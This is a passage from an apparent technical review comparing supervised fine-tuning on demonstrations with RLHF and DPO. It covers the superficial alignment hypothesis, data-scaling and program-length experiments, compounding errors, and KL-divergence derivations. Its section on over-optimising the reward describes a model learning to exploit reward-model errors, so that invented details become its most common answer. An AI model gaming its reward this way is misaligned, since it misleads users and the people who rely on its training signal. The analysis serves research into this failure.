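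None of these measurements favours demonstrations over RLHF. Lin and colleagues found similar shares of shifted tokens after either kind of training, but they compared Llama-2-chat only with its base model, so their figures can't separate the effect of RLHF from that of the supervised fine-tuning before it. One of their supervised models, Vicuna, was also trained on answers from ChatGPT, which was trained with RLHF. Chen and colleagues' output layer copied a model trained with RLHF. It shows that a simple correction can store that model's refusals, but it doesn't show that demonstrations would have taught them, and LIMA's demonstrations did not teach them.

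A method that changes fewer token choices can still achieve as much. *The Imitation Game* (2026) and *Sparse but Critical* both report that reinforcement learning changed fewer token choices than supervised fine-tuning did. If the number of changed tokens measured how superficial a method is, reinforcement learning would be the more superficial method, even though it substantially improved the models' reasoning.

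## How much data and information adaptation needs

Researchers have also measured how much data or information it takes to adapt a pretrained model. They count either the training examples or the bits in the shortest program that gets the model to a given score.

### Scores and the number of examples

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, objected that LIMA and its successors had mostly tested chat, where style matters a lot, so they chose tasks with right and wrong answers. They read the hypothesis as three claims: that models learn all their knowledge in pretraining, that post-training is largely about style, and that a few examples can saturate performance on a task. This reading is stronger than LIMA's own claims, which were only that models learn their knowledge "almost entirely" in pretraining and that a small dataset could "sufficiently"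 tune a model.

They fine-tuned base versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on 100 examples of a task, then 500, 1,000 and so on until the data ran out. The scores rose roughly as a power law,

P = aD^(1/b)

where P is the score, D is the number of examples, and a and b are constants fitted to each model and task. For Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, a is 19.47 and b is 7.66. With 1,000 examples the formula gives 48%, close to the 46.5% that the model scored. With all 7,500 it gives 62%. The last column of the table, calculated from the fitted constants, shows by how much ten times as many examples would raise this model's score in relative terms.

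| Task | Training data | Most examples | Gain from ten times the data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grade-school mathematics | GSM8K | 7,500 | 35% |
| Multi-hop questions | SubQA | 2,700 | 34% |
| Programming | StarCoder Self-Align | 10,000 | 10% |
| Following precise instructions | Conifer | 5,000 | 21% |
| Following precise instructions | Dolly | 15,000 | 12% |

A multi-hop question takes more than one step to answer, such as which government post the star of a certain film held. IFEval, the test used for both Conifer and Dolly, checks whether a model follows rules such as "do not use commas". Of the two datasets, only Conifer has prompts with constraints of this kind, which probably explains why extra Conifer examples helped more than extra Dolly examples.

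The formula is only approximate. Each curve is based on a handful of points, and the one for GSM8K would pass 100% at about 280,000 examples. But mathematics scores were clearly still rising at 1,000 examples. They also rose on GSM1k, a newer set of similar problems, so leaked test questions do not explain the improvement.

Pretraining also mattered a lot. On the fitted curves, Llama 3 70B reaches 53% on GSM8K with 100 examples, while the 8B model reaches only 47% with 1,000.

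To see what the extra examples taught, Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the models' wrong answers by type of mistake. Every training solution broke the problem into smaller questions and gave the final answer after a marker. The models had mostly learned this format after 100 examples, but their reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling as the training set grew to its full size. The researchers conclude that models improve their reasoning in post-training "or learn to apply it effectively". The second possibility is compatible with the superficial alignment hypothesis, because post-training might only make a model more reliable at solving problems it could already solve.

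They also trained Llama 3 8B on LIMA's dataset and compared it with the version trained on 1,000 GSM8K examples. The LIMA version solved 14.7% of the test problems, while the GSM8K version solved 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o judged the same answers using LIMA's grading prompt, it preferred the LIMA version 84.4% of the time and the GSM8K version 0.24% of the time. On multi-hop questions, it preferred the more accurate model. A preference vote can therefore strongly favor the model that is worse at math, at least when the judge is a language model.

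### News from after pretraining

Raghavendra and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuning can add knowledge. They collected 100 news events from after March 2023, when Llama 3 8B's pretraining data ended, and wrote a direct question and a multi-hop question about each. For example, Miley Cyrus had the most streamed song of 2023 on Spotify. The direct question was which artist had that song, and the multi-hop question was who that artist's father is.

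They tested the base model and a version fine-tuned on older multi-hop questions. They gave each version the news either by fine-tuning it on the direct questions and their answers or by putting the relevant event in the prompt. The table shows the percentage of questions each version got right.

| | Base, direct | Base, multi-hop | Tuned, direct | Tuned, multi-hop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
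| Before the news | 8 | 12 | 32 | 27 |
| After fine-tuning on the news | 65 | 37 | 81 | 55 |
| With the event in the prompt | 49 | 34 | 86 | 71 |

They conclude from these results that training a model to reason helps it learn and use new knowledge. The fine-tuning results support this only weakly. The tuned model scored higher on multi-hop questions, 55 against 37, but it had started 15 points ahead. It gained 28 points from the news, compared with 25 for the base model. The base model gained more on direct questions.

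The results are more convincing when the event is in the prompt. In that test, the tuned model gained 44 points on multi-hop questions, while the base model gained 22. Some of that difference is probably general skill at answering questions, since a base model fine-tuned on LIMA's data scored 48 on the same test. The remaining gap, between 48 and the tuned model's 71, is better evidence that practice in multi-hop reasoning taught the model to use facts it had just read.

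Both versions answered many more questions after training on the news, so post-training can add facts. That refutes the claim that models learn everything in pretraining, but it does little to refute the claim that they learn almost everything there. Raghavendra and colleagues call the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification", which is fair for their version of it. They used only supervised fine-tuning and left RLHF for future work.

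### A thousand worked solutions

A few months later, two teams reported large gains in competition mathematics from about as many examples as LIMA had used. For *s1* (January 2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 problems with long worked solutions. They had Google's Gemini write solutions to 59,000 problems and picked 1,000 that were hard, varied and cleanly formatted. Training took 26 minutes on 16 processors. They also tested budget forcing, in which the word "Wait" replaces the model's end-of-thinking signal, so the model carries on and often corrects itself.

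In February 2025, Ye, Huang and colleagues (*LIMO*) fine-tuned the same model on 817 problems. They started with tens of millions of candidates, removed those that existing models could solve easily, and chose solutions that explained and checked each step. The table gives both teams' scores on AIME 2024, a contest for strong high-school students, and MATH500, a broader set of competition problems.

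| Model | Examples | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | none | 26.7 | 84.0 | Muennighoff and colleagues |
| s1 | 1,000 | 50.0 | 92.6 | Muennighoff and colleagues |
| s1 with budget forcing | 1,000 | 56.7 | 93.0 | Muennighoff and colleagues |
| DeepSeek's distilled 32B model | 800,000 | 72.6 | 94.3 | Muennighoff and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | none | 16.5 | 79.4 | Ye and colleagues |
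| Same model, trained on NuminaMath | 100,000 | 6.5 | 59.2 | Ye and colleagues |
| Same model, trained on OpenThoughts | 114,000 | 50.2 | 80.6 | Ye and colleagues |
| LIMO | 817 | 57.1 | 94.8 | Ye and colleagues |

The s1 and LIMO papers report different AIME scores for the same untuned model, so small differences between their tuned models' scores mean little. AIME has only 30 problems, so each one is worth 3.3 points.

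The choice of examples mattered. When Muennighoff and colleagues trained on 1,000 of their problems picked at random, the AIME score was 36.7. Training on all 59,000 gave 53.3, which is one more problem than s1 solved without budget forcing. DeepSeek's distilled model, which also used only supervised fine-tuning, did much better with 800,000 examples. Muennighoff and colleagues say it is an open question whether 1,000 examples could match it.

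These results appear to extend LIMA's claim from chat to reasoning, but the models may already have learned a great deal about mathematics in pretraining. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that their model had seen large amounts of reasoning in pretraining and that their examples only activated the ability, much as LIMA proposes. Ye and colleagues note that recent pretraining includes far more mathematics than before. By their figures, Llama 3's developers used 3.7 trillion tokens for mathematical reasoning alone, twice the total used to train Llama 2.

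Ye and colleagues also trained an older model, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, on LIMO's 817 examples. It has the same size and architecture as Qwen2.5 but was pretrained on less mathematics, and it scored only 10.0 on AIME and about 60 on MATH500. A few examples evidently aren't enough for a model that learned too little mathematics in pretraining. Pretraining may not explain the whole gap between the two models, though, because Alibaba had already post-trained both.

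That is also the main weakness of s1 and LIMO as evidence for the hypothesis. Neither team started from a base model, so their results show how little further training an assistant needed to improve at mathematics. The solutions they trained on also came largely from other models. LIMO's sources included DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek had trained by reinforcement learning, and *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that the s1 team later replaced Gemini's solutions with DeepSeek-R1's. Like Vicuna's ChatGPT conversations, these demonstrations passed on some of what another model had already learned through reinforcement learning.

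### Repetition instead of more data

By 2026, small reasoning datasets had become common. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) reports that fewer than 1,000 selected examples are often enough to bring out reasoning, and that 10 have worked in extreme cases.

Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned base models for a fixed number of updates while varying the number of distinct examples. Olmo3-7B scored 12 to 26 points higher on AIME and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, after 128 passes over 400 examples than after one pass over 51,200. The researchers had tuned the learning rate for the single pass, so the setup did not favour repetition.

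Much of what models learned from the repetition was how to finish their answers. After a single pass, they finished only 24% of their answers before reaching the length limit, compared with about 89% after 32 passes. An unfinished answer usually scores zero, however good its reasoning. Training on solutions with wrong final answers also worked about as well as training on correct ones. s1 fits this pattern, since an automatic grader judged only 53.6% of its training solutions correct. The models must have learned how to work through a problem more than they learned the mathematics in the examples.

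More data still helped when the examples came from a good teacher. With training solutions from the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, increasing training from 6,400 to 25,600 updates raised the best share of problems solved in at least one of several attempts from 55.0% to 66.6%. The same increase lowered that share when the solutions came from a 0.6-billion-parameter model.

Heavy repetition can make a model's skills easier to lose in later training. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) compares a model trained repeatedly on a small set of solutions with one that saw 4,480 different solutions once each. The first model lost more of its reasoning performance in later training, although its accuracy beforehand did not predict this. Five updates on new problems, 160 examples in all, restored almost all of the lost performance. So did 20 updates on answers to chat prompts unrelated to mathematics,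 which suggests that the model still had the ability but had become less likely to use it.

In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026), a small amount of supervised training on only the form of a solution taught that form to a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2. The model's reasoning then improved during reinforcement learning. This agrees with the split between style and reasoning that Raghavendra and colleagues found, although they used a different method to improve reasoning.

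### The length of the shortest program

The experiments so far measure superficiality in different ways. LIMA counted examples, Chen and colleagues limited training to one layer, and URIAL used only a prompt. Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured all three on one scale, in bits.

They begin with a task T, which consists of possible inputs, the probability of each, and a function S that scores an answer. In grade-school mathematics, one input might be "how many fruits are three apples and two oranges?", and S gives 1 to "five" and 0 to a wrong answer. The score of a program P is its average over the inputs:

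score(P) = E[S(x, P(x))]

The complexity of the task at performance δ is the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ:

C(T, δ) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }

A program that solves 90% of word problems from scratch would presumably be very long, because it would have to contain everything needed to read English and do arithmetic. If the program can also use the weights θ of a pretrained model, it may be much shorter. Vergara-Browne and colleagues write this length as C(T, δ | θ) and define the information that the model contains about the task as the difference:

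I(T, δ; θ) = C(T, δ) − C(T, δ | θ)

In these terms, the hypothesis is that for many useful tasks, C(T, δ) is large but C(T, δ | θ) is small, even at a high δ.

Each way of adapting a model then becomes a way of writing a short program. A fine-tuning program contains compressed training examples, unpacks them, trains the model on them and answers the question. A prompting program contains a compressed prompt. A third kind contains an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained in advance and stored at 16 bits each. The program's length is the size of this content plus a short Python script, and standard software libraries count as part of the computer.

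The pretrained model itself compresses the text. With a method called arithmetic coding, a token that the model gives probability p takes about −log₂ p bits, so a token with probability 1/4 takes 2 bits. Predictable text therefore takes few bits to store.

LIMA's dataset has about 750,000 tokens, counting prompts and answers. Suppose that the base model compresses them to 2 bits each on average (the real figure may differ). They then take

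750,000 × 2 = 1,500,000 bits

or about 190 kilobytes. LLaMA 65B takes 130 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, nearly 700,000 times as much. Going over the data ten times adds almost nothing to the program's length, because the script can simply repeat the training. URIAL's prompt of 1,011 tokens would take only about 250 bytes at the same rate, and an adapter with a million parameters would take 2 megabytes.

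### From half a kilobyte to six gigabytes

Vergara-Browne and colleagues searched for short programs using three pretrained models: the 7 and 32 billion parameter versions of Olmo 3, and SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters. They took each model from the end of the first stage of pretraining, before mid-training could expose it to instructions with answers.

Without adaptation, the three models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised Olmo3-32B to 72.2%. Most of the shortest programs that performed well used prompts, and the script for a prompt takes 3,704 bits before the prompt itself is included. If this program used one, the prompt added only about 650 bits. In English-to-French translation, a 3,992-bit program raised Olmo3-7B's score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, from 22.6 to 34.4.

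Higher scores needed much larger programs. Olmo3-32B reached 78.4% on GSM8K with a program of about 150 kilobytes, so the last 6 points took more than 250 times as many bits as the entire first program. On IFEval, the best scores needed a little over a megabyte. SmolLM3's GSM8K score stopped improving only at about 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the size of all the model's parameters. At that point the program contains a complete retrained model, so the adaptation is not superficial in this sense.

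By contrast, the scores of the released versions of SmolLM3 and Olmo3-7B, which had gone through their developers' full post-training, hardly improved with extra length beyond about 10,000 bits (1.25 kilobytes). SmolLM3's best GSM8K score also rose from 58.4% to 82.8%. Vergara-Browne and colleagues interpret this to mean that post-training makes abilities from pretraining easy to access.

However, as Vergara-Browne and colleagues point out, the developers had included the training data for both GSM8K and IFEval in post-training. The weights therefore already contained some of the information that a program would otherwise have had to supply. SmolLM3's post-training was not small either, using 37.5 billion tokens, or about 150 gigabytes, compared with 32 terabytes in the first stage of pretraining.

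The measured lengths are also only upper bounds, because no procedure can calculate the shortest program in general. The complexity of a task without any model is even harder to estimate, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues could not measure how much information the models contained. They also found no principled way to choose a length below which a program counts as superficial, so they report the whole trade-off between length and score. A half-kilobyte program that scores 72% seems superficial by any standard and a six-gigabyte one does not, but people can reasonably disagree about a megabyte.

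### The reply to earlier critics

Vergara-Browne and colleagues use this trade-off to answer objections from Raghavendra and colleagues and from Lambert, who had argued that if pretraining supplied the abilities, a few examples should bring a model to its best score. The new definition does not imply this. It concerns how much information a model needs to reach a given score, and the last few points may require a great deal.

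Chen and colleagues concluded that the mathematical ability their new output layer could not recover was more than superficial. Vergara-Browne and colleagues trained only the output layer of Olmo3-7B and got programs that were longer and less accurate than the best they had found. They see no reason why superficial knowledge must be confined to one layer, since a short prompt can change how every layer processes a problem.

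The replies work, but partly because the restated hypothesis is weaker. LIMA said that alignment teaches a model which formats to use. The restated hypothesis is only that adaptation takes little information, and a small amount of information can still be new knowledge. Suppose each of the 100 news events takes 100 bits. Together they would take 10,000 bits, just over a kilobyte. Learning them would count as superficial by most people's standards for program length, although no model could have known them from pretraining.

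### A small change and the best way to find it

Even if the superficial alignment hypothesis is true, demonstrations aren't necessarily better than RLHF. The hypothesis is about how much post-training adds to a model, so it doesn't establish whether demonstrations or comparisons are the better way to find what to add.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues' definition measures the length of the finished program, not the work of finding it. If RLHF produced a 100-kilobyte adapter that made a better assistant than any set of demonstrations of the same size, the hypothesis would be true and RLHF would still be the better method. LIMO's 817 examples also make a short program, but finding them took a search through tens of millions of problems.

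Evidence against the hypothesis does not favour RLHF either. Raghavendra and colleagues got their improvements by training on more demonstrations, so their results are, if anything, a reason to collect more of them.

One experiment suggests that the smallest changes to a model can be easier to find with rewards. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K by adjusting only a few numbers, each of which changed many weights at once. They compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning in which a checker rewarded correct answers. Before this training, the model scored 76%.

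| Numbers trained | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 13 | 83% | 91% |
| 120 | 84% | 95% |

Thirteen numbers take up 26 bytes. Supervised fine-tuning needed changes 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same performance.

Morris and colleagues suggest that a demonstration contains many details irrelevant to correctness, such as word choice, and that supervised training makes the model learn all of them. A right-or-wrong reward provides at most one bit of information per attempt, all of it about correctness. With so few numbers to adjust, the model has no room for the irrelevant details.

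This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it in isolation. In reinforcement learning the model trained on its own answers, while in supervised training it trained on the dataset's, so the methods differed in more than the reward. Alibaba had already post-trained the model, and Morris and colleagues acknowledge that Qwen models may have seen similar problems in pretraining. The checker had access to the correct answers, which human raters often don't. A human rater's choice between two answers also provides at most one bit, but some of that information may reflect the rater's taste for length or a confident tone.

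## Theoretical arguments for comparisons over demonstrations

Although a comparison contains far less information than a demonstration, researchers have given several theoretical reasons to expect better results from comparisons. Some of these are really reasons to train a model on its own answers, which does not require comparisons.

### Judging and writing

The simplest argument for comparisons is that people can often recognise answers better than any they could write. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce its demonstrators' answers, so the model should end up writing about as well as they do. Someone who would struggle to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old can still pick the better of two explanations, and a model trained on many such choices may explain it better than that person could.

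*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) adds that comparisons are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. It also gives an example of the limits of imitation, which is that if half of all people believe a misconception, a model should know about it but should not state it as true half the time.

However, developers can raise the limit by hiring better writers, giving them more time or letting them edit the model's drafts. They can also use judgement to choose the demonstrations, as LIMA did by taking highly voted answers from Stack Exchange. The argument fails when judging is as hard as writing; for example, a rater who can't follow a proof can't reliably choose the better of two proofs.

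### The model's own mistakes

During supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to predict each token of a demonstration from the correct tokens before it. When it answers a user, it predicts each token from its own earlier output, including any mistakes, and the demonstrations contain no examples of how to continue after those mistakes.

This problem is well known in imitation learning, which trains a system to copy an expert at a task such as driving. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting errors can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose the task has T steps, each step costs at most 1, and the learner departs from the expert's choice with average probability ε in the situations the expert encounters. Then

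J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

where J is the expected total cost. The learner has T chances to make its first mistake, and each mistake can lead to unfamiliar situations in which it gets up to T further steps wrong.

Suppose a learner produces a chain of 100 yes-or-no outputs, each depending on the one before, and makes a mistake on average once every 1,000 steps. If someone corrects the chain after every step, the expected number of wrong outputs is 0.1. If the learner has to work from its own outputs, one mistake makes every later output wrong until another mistake reverses it, and the expected number rises to about 4.7. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) quotes the formula for the second figure from earlier work.

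DAgger reduces compounding errors by letting the learner act, asking the expert what to do in each situation the learner reaches, and retraining the learner on all the data so far. The extra loss then grows only in proportion to T, if the expert could recover from any mistake within a few steps. Since DAgger still uses demonstrations, the argument from compounding errors favours training on situations that the model itself creates, but not comparisons in particular. Labellers could provide demonstrations for those situations by correcting the model's drafts.

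It is less clear how far the result applies to text. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that no algorithm, even one that can question the expert, can avoid quadratic growth without further assumptions. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) gives assumptions under which ordinary supervised training avoids it. The learner must use the same model at every step, train with the log loss and be able to represent the expert exactly, and the expert must always do the same thing in the same situation.

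Language models meet the first two conditions but probably not the others, since human writers vary and no model represents them exactly. In one of Foster and colleagues' tests, a small language model had to close a series of brackets in the right order, and it made more errors as the length increased. They attribute this to the expert's behaviour becoming harder to represent.

Experiments on text do find that errors can lead to more errors. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri et al., 2022) reports that accumulated errors make generated text worse. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) separates this effect from the difficulty of a long context by editing the earlier turns of a task. Models were much more accurate at turn 100 when all their earlier turns were correct than when some contained errors, and larger models did not fix this.

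*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025), however, argues that long outputs are not bound to fail, because most tokens are easy to predict and models often correct themselves mid-answer. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) doubt that the usual reasoning about recovery applies to a model that can add tokens but not delete them. If a model has written that people went to the sun, it can only add a correction, which may be enough to rescue a mathematical solution but would spoil a bedtime story.

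Compounding errors probably matter less for a one-paragraph answer than for an agent carrying out a long task. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 2,518 agent runs in which the agents often failed to recover from a first mistake and rarely noticed their own errors. Hard tasks may explain part of this pattern, since they cause more mistakes and make recovery harder.

### Facts the model does not know

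Another argument is that demonstrations can teach a model to invent facts. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who was leading a team on ChatGPT and RLHF, made this case in a talk at UC Berkeley in April 2023, titled "RL and Truthfulness - Towards TruthGPT" according to The Decoder. *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Goldberg, 2023) explains the argument at more length. Goldberg, a computer scientist, had been puzzled that demonstrations were not enough. He was not convinced by the suggestion that supervised training unfairly penalises equally good wordings, because supervised training works well in practice.

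The argument assumes that developers don't know which facts a model has learned. Suppose a demonstration correctly names the mayor of a small town in 1969. If the model learned the name in pretraining, the example trains it to recall what it learned. If it didn't, it may memorise this one answer, or it may learn to give a plausible name whenever someone asks about a mayor. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers. Invented names are usually wrong and score badly, so the model should learn to give names it learned in pretraining or decline to answer.

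Goldberg writes that this argument "provably holds" and that developers must therefore use reinforcement learning for such questions. That conclusion is too strong, because developers can partly find out what a model knows by asking it each question several times. They could then write demonstrations that give the answer to questions the model usually gets right and "I don't know" to the rest. Training on these demonstrations is supervised fine-tuning, although it depends on checking the model's own answers. Goldberg counts any method with an external scoring function as reinforcement learning, so the disagreement is partly about terms.

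Reinforcement learning solves the problem only if a wrong answer scores lower than "I don't know". If a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, the model loses nothing by guessing, so it should always guess. If a wrong answer instead earns −3 and "I don't know" earns 0, answering has an expected score of p − 3(1 − p), where p is the probability that the model is right, so it should answer only when p is above 75%. Goldberg suggests a scheme of this kind but says it is hard to get right. He also notes that if a model never says "I don't know", reinforcement learning can't reward it for doing so, and the model may need some demonstrations first.

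If raters prefer a confident false answer to an honest "I don't know", RLHF will reinforce the confident false answers it was supposed to prevent. The case for comparisons is therefore strongest when someone can check the answers.

### Two directions of KL divergence

Demonstrators write in many styles, some better than others, and the supervised loss trains the model to give probability to all of them. RLHF may also help here, because it can concentrate probability on the answers that score well.

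Researchers often explain this difference through KL divergence, which depends on the order of the two distributions. If p is the target and q is the model, the two directions are

forward: KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) log[p(y) / q(y)]

reverse: KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(y) log[q(y) / p(y)]

Supervised fine-tuning minimises the forward divergence from the demonstrations to the model, which is large when the model rarely gives an answer that is common in the demonstrations. The reverse divergence is large when the model often gives an answer that is rare in the demonstrations.

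Suppose half the demonstrations for the moon prompt tell a simple story, half give a technical account, and almost none are a muddle of the two. The table compares two imperfect models, using invented numbers.

| | Story | Technical | Muddle | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Demonstrations | 49.95% | 49.95% | 0.1% | | |
| Broad model | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0.22 | 0.88 |
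| Narrow model | 99.8% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 2.76 | 0.68 |

The forward direction favours the broad model, even though a fifth of that model's answers are muddled. The narrow model does better under the reverse direction, even though it now almost never gives technical accounts.

RLHF favours good answers mainly because its target differs from that of supervised tuning and depends on the reward. The direction of the divergence explains less. It matters only when the model matches its target imperfectly, since an exact match would have zero divergence in both directions. The reverse direction also doesn't select the better style. A narrow model that wrote only technical accounts would have the same reverse divergence as one that told only stories.

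### The best model under the KL penalty

A short derivation gives that target. For a single prompt, RLHF tries to maximise the average reward minus the KL penalty:

Σ π(y) [r(y) − β log(π(y) / π₀(y))]

As before, π is the model in training, π₀ is the supervised model and β is the strength of the penalty. Now define a new distribution

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

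r(y) = β log[π*(y) / π₀(y)] + β log Z

Putting this into the objective turns it into

β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so π* is the best possible model. RLHF therefore minimises a reverse KL divergence, but its target is the supervised model reweighted by the reward.

Suppose the supervised model gives a technical account with probability 0.8 and tells a simple story with probability 0.2, the rewards are 0 and 1 respectively, and β is 0.5. The weights are 0.8 × e⁰ = 0.8 and 0.2 × e² ≈ 1.48. Dividing each by their total, 2.28, lowers the probability of the technical account to about 0.35 and raises that of the story to about 0.65. With β at 2, the story's probability would rise only to 0.29, and with β at 0.1, the model would tell the story almost every time.

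An answer with zero probability under the supervised model still has zero probability after RLHF. So in theory, RLHF only changes how often a model gives answers it could already have given, which fits the superficial alignment hypothesis. But a language model gives nearly every sequence of tokens at least a tiny probability, and the exponential weighting by reward can turn an answer that no user would ever have seen into a common one.

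### From the optimum to DPO

Rafailov and colleagues used the same equations to remove the separate reward model. The formula for r(y) above expresses the reward in terms of the best model's probabilities. Nobody can calculate Z in practice, because it is a sum over every possible answer, but the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Both answers have the same prompt and so the same Z, which cancels. Substituting the difference into the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss:

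loss = −log σ(β log[π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)] − β log[π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)])

In the moon example, the difference inside the brackets is 0.5 × [log(0.65/0.2) − log(0.35/0.8)], or about 1, which matches the difference between the original rewards.

DPO raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and makes larger changes when the model ranks the pair wrongly. It trains on a fixed set of comparisons, much as supervised fine-tuning trains on a fixed set of demonstrations, and the model writes no new answers during training. In Rafailov and colleagues' test on Reddit summaries, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO. Comparisons can therefore be useful without reinforcement learning in the usual sense.

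### Training on the best-rated samples

Developers can also fine-tune a model on the best of several answers it writes, using the ordinary supervised loss. OpenAI trained its FeedME models partly this way, on highly rated answers.

In the moon example, the supervised model tells the story 20% of the time. If it writes five answers, the probability that at least one tells the story is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 0.67. A model that learned to imitate the best of five would thus tell the story about as often as the RLHF optimum with β at 0.5, and repeating the process would raise that share further.

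The boundary with reinforcement learning is thin. A basic reinforcement learning algorithm has the model write answers y and changes its parameters in the direction

average of r(y) ∇ log π(y | x)

where ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction that most increases the answer's log probability. If good answers have a reward of 1 and bad ones 0, the bad answers drop out and what remains is a supervised update on the good ones. *CS336 Lecture 17*, a set of lecture notes, accordingly treats the basic algorithm as supervised fine-tuning weighted by reward.

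Discarding bad answers may waste useful information. Goldberg argues from learning theory that a careless teacher who shows only correct examples can mislead a learner by leaving out important ones. A learner who can propose an answer and be told it is wrong has some protection against this.

Rafailov and colleagues' results fit this argument. Fine-tuning on only the preferred summary from each pair did not significantly improve the supervised model, while DPO did improve it using the same pairs. But choosing the better of two answers is weak selection, which in the moon example would raise the story's share only from 20% to 36%. When they had a model write 128 replies to a user and a reward model pick the best, the results were about as good as DPO's. That takes too much computation to do for every request, and they did not test whether a model fine-tuned on the chosen replies would do as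 well.

### Why reinforcement learning might still help

One reason to doubt that the reinforcement learning step adds anything is that all of the reward model's information about human preferences comes from the comparisons, and the language model's new answers contain no new human judgements. Processing data can't add information about its source, a result known in information theory as the data processing inequality. Swamy and colleagues prove that RLHF and direct training on comparisons reach the same solution under idealised conditions, including that the reward models and language models can represent the same set of preferences.

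Their experiments on Reddit summaries did not match this theory. They used DPO throughout so that a difference between algorithms could not explain the results. They trained one version directly on the human comparisons. For the other, the model wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model trained on the same human comparisons ranked them, and they trained on the best and worst. With GPT-4o as the judge, the second version's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher across different amounts of data.

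Swamy and colleagues favor an explanation based on the gap between judging and writing. If judging a summary is simpler than writing one, a network may need fewer comparisons to learn to judge than to write. Reinforcement learning then has to search only among models that are best according to some simple judge, while direct training searches among all models. In support of this, a reward model much smaller than the writing model chose summaries almost as well as one the same size as the writing model.

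The explanation also predicts that the advantage should disappear when judging is no easier than writing, and Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways. First, they asked for two-word summaries, which are easy to write, and the extra step improved the win rate by about one point at most. Second, they scored summaries by ROUGE-L. A perfect judge would then have to know the reference summary for every post, and could copy it out instead of writing a new one. In this test, the extra step brought no improvement. Some rival explanations fit the results less well. For example, if extra samples merely made training easier, nearly tripling the number of prompts should have helped, but it made almost no difference.

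These are good tests because the predictions could easily have failed. But they all involve short summaries and fairly small models, and Swamy and colleagues claim only that they found less evidence against this explanation than against the others. The tests also evaluated two ways of using comparisons, and did not test comparisons against demonstrations. The information argument is not a reason to avoid collecting comparisons, because they contain human judgements that a set of demonstrations lacks.

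### Over-optimising the reward

In RLHF, the model can learn to exploit errors in the reward model, a problem that supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations avoids. Schulman (2023), in *Proxy objectives in reinforcement learning from human feedback*, describes RLHF as a chain of approximations, each of which can widen the gap between the result people want and the one they get. Raters' choices only approximate what is good for users, and the reward model approximates those choices.

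The formula for the optimum shows how a rare error can become the most common answer. Suppose that 1% of the supervised model's answers about the moon contain an exciting but invented detail, 79% are technical accounts and 20% are simple stories. The reward model correctly scores the technical accounts at 0 and the simple stories at 1, but mistakenly scores the invented answers at 3. With β at 0.5, the optimum gives an invented answer 64% of the time. A stronger penalty, with β at 2, keeps invented answers below 4%, but simple stories then reach only 28%. Stiennon and colleagues found the same trade-off when they varied the penalty on summarisation models.

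Supervised fine-tuning copies its demonstrators' mistakes, but it doesn't optimise a score, which could make a rare mistake common. Avoiding reinforcement learning does not always remove this risk. DPO infers a reward from the same limited comparisons, and Rafailov and colleagues leave open whether a slight decline late in one of their experiments was over-optimisation. Training on the best-rated samples has the same weakness if a reward model rates them, because the more answers it scores, the more likely it is to give a bad one a high score.

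## Experiments that add RLHF to the same supervised model

The fairest way to find out what RLHF adds is to train a copy of a supervised model further on comparisons and test it against the original. Both models have the same pretraining and demonstrations, so those can't explain any difference between them. InstructGPT's test against its supervised baseline came close to this design, but PPO started from a different supervised model.

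The copy trained with RLHF has advantages besides the method. It has learned from additional judgements and used more compute, and it usually writes longer answers, which raters often like regardless of content. A complete test would correct for length and spend an equal budget on more demonstrations for the original model.

### Llama 2

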